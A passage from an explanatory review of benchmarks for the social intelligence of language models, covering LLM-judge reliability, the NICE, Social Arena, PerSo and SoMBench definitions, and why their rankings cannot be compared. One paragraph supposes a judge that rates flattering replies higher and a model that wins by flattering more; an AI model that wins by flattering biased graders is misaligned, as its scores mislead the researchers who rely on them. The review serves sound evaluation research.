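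LLM judges do better on narrower questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two of them rated how far replies to distressed users soothed them, offered another way of seeing the problem, or endorsed what they said. Their agreement with the average rating of two clinically trained experts, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.63 to 0.72. The experts agreed with each other at 0.80 on soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* found a similar pattern. Experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour, and LLM judges were generally reliable where experts were, and much more reliable than online workers.

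Judges are also better at rating a model as a whole than at rating a single reply. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' and people's ratings of single replies correlated at only 0.14 for deference, and the highest correlation was 0.60, for guardedness. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model.

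Averaging helps when a judge's errors are random. Suppose people prefer model A's reply to model B's in 60 per cent of comparisons, and the judge matches their preference 70 per cent of the time. The judge will prefer A in (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 54 per cent of comparisons. Over 2,000 comparisons, that almost always puts A first. But if the judge rates flattering replies higher and B flatters more, the errors all favour B, and more comparisons will only make the wrong result look more certain.

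A researcher who has checked a judge for such biases can reasonably use it to rank models. It is riskier to use a judge to decide whether a single reply was good, as Sotopia-RL did when it rewarded a model for each remark. In either case, the researcher should check the judge on the behaviour in question. For example, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) chose its judge by comparing several models against 405 labels from three psychology experts.

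### The two definitions side by side

| | NICE | Social Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Perception, and understanding and insight | Seven kinds of mental state |
| Acting | Communication, using emotional information and managing relationships | Behaviour that fits the situation |
| Staying consistent | Self-consistency, with 5% of the weight | Role consistency, one of the three main parts |
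| Learning from others | Imitation and adaptive learning, with 16% of the weight | Not included |
| Norms and morality | A separate category, with 11% of the weight | Mostly in the instructions to annotators |

Both definitions include understanding and acting, as Thorndike's and Vernon's did, and both add consistency, which psychologists did not usually include for people. Wang and colleagues explain that people are naturally consistent, while a model may slip out of character. This matters for a game or a companion chatbot. But a person who speaks in the same style at a funeral as at a party is consistent and tactless, so consistency is useful only with a sense of when to adapt.

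The two benchmarks differ most clearly in how they treat learning. Someone who notices that a joke has hurt a friend and stops making such jokes shows an important social skill. Social Arena cannot measure this skill from single replies. Qi and colleagues include learning in their definition, but they test it with written questions about what somebody should do after receiving feedback. A model could answer these questions well and still repeat its own mistakes with a real user.

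The two benchmarks treat norms more similarly than it seems, because both need somebody to decide which behaviour is acceptable. Qi and colleagues test norms with a separate set of questions, so they can report how well a model knows them, but they give the result little weight. Wang and colleagues consider norms when judging every reply, which is closer to how people use them but makes it harder to tell whether a model lost because it was rude, dishonest or dull.

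Neither definition has a separate part for remembering people, which Weis and Süß counted as one of five abilities. NICE comes closest, since its adaptive learning includes getting to know over time how somebody tends to respond.

### Two narrower definitions from the same year

*PerSo* uses only the cognitive and behavioural parts of the 2024 taxonomy. It does not claim to give a complete definition, and it says that success at persuasion does not establish social wisdom.

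The researchers tested whether simple tricks could solve their behavioural task, which is to pick the reply that changed a Reddit user's mind. Always choosing the longer reply was right 65.5 per cent of the time. The best model scored 76 per cent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62 per cent, lower than always choosing the longer reply. The researchers then removed 33 pairs in which the successful reply was about five or more times as long as the other. Based on the earlier figure, choosing the longer reply would be right in about 98 of the remaining 167 pairs, or 59 per cent, while the best model still scored 71 per cent. The best models must therefore be using something besides length.

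The three human participants also completed the Tromsø questionnaire on social intelligence. Their ranking on self-reported social skills matched their ranking on the behavioural task. With three people, that would happen by chance one time in six, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

*ZenGen* defines social intelligence as the capacity to reason about people and social contexts, and to let that reasoning guide behaviour. Its benchmark, SoMBench, divides mental states, social interaction and norms into 17 narrower abilities and 71 kinds of task. Each kind of task has a written description of the evidence a question must contain and the mistake a weak model is likely to make, which makes it easier to say why an answer is wrong. Models did especially badly at detecting inconsistent beliefs (41 per cent on average) and at predicting how a conflict would escalate (44 per cent).

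Although the definition mentions behaviour, the benchmark mostly tests reasoning. Of its 3,481 questions, 481 are open-ended. These require an explanation, a prediction or a proposed strategy, and no other person responds to what the model writes.

### Why the rankings cannot be compared

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked last of five models on NICE, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked first of 20 on SoMBench. The two benchmarks differ in questions, scoring and the models compared, so these rankings don't show that Claude became much more socially intelligent between versions.

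| | What the model does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| NICE | Ranks three responses | Matches the experts' order |
| Social Arena | Plays a character for one turn | Annotators prefer its reply |
| PerSo | Predicts a reaction, or rates two replies | Matches what a Reddit user later wrote or did |
| SoMBench | Answers questions about a situation | Matches the answer key, or satisfies automated judges |

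The same model can get two quite different scores on one benchmark. In the main ranking of 20 models on SoMBench, Qwen3-8B scored 42.7 per cent and Qwen3-14B scored 46.0. In a later table in the same report, they scored 49.2 and 52.7, probably because the settings differed. Qwen3-32B was more than three points ahead of Qwen3-14B in the main ranking but slightly behind it in the later table.

A benchmark's format can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues found that a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with free-form replies. Similarly, one benchmark's rankings for gender bias were closer to its own rankings for racial bias than to another benchmark's rankings for gender bias. NICE and Social Arena might therefore rank models differently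 even if their definitions were identical.

To find out whether the benchmarks measure the same thing, researchers would have to test the same models on all of them and on some non-social tests. No published study appears to have done this for NICE and Social Arena. The closest is a comparison by the ZenGen team, which tested 15 models on SoMBench and four older benchmarks. Of the older four, HiToM covers beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks; FANToM covers who knows what in a conversation; EmoBench covers emotions; and ToMBench covers many mental states.

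Eight of the 15 models were the team's own, trained on social reasoning. Across the other seven, scores on any two of the five tests correlate at 0.87 to 0.98. These high correlations suggest convergent validity, but they could reflect general ability rather than social intelligence. The seven models range from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.5, and an algebra test would probably rank them in a similar order. Separating the two explanations would require a non-social test for comparison. All five tests also consist mostly or entirely of questions with set answers, so none of them shows how a model behaves in conversation.

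The team's training provides a more informative comparison because it changed one model without changing its size. After the first stage of training, the smallest model's score rose from 66 to 79 per cent on HiToM, which tests the tracking of nested beliefs, but fell from 49 to 47 per cent on SoMBench, which covers a wider range of social questions. The two tests must therefore measure at least partly different skills, even though stronger models score higher on both.
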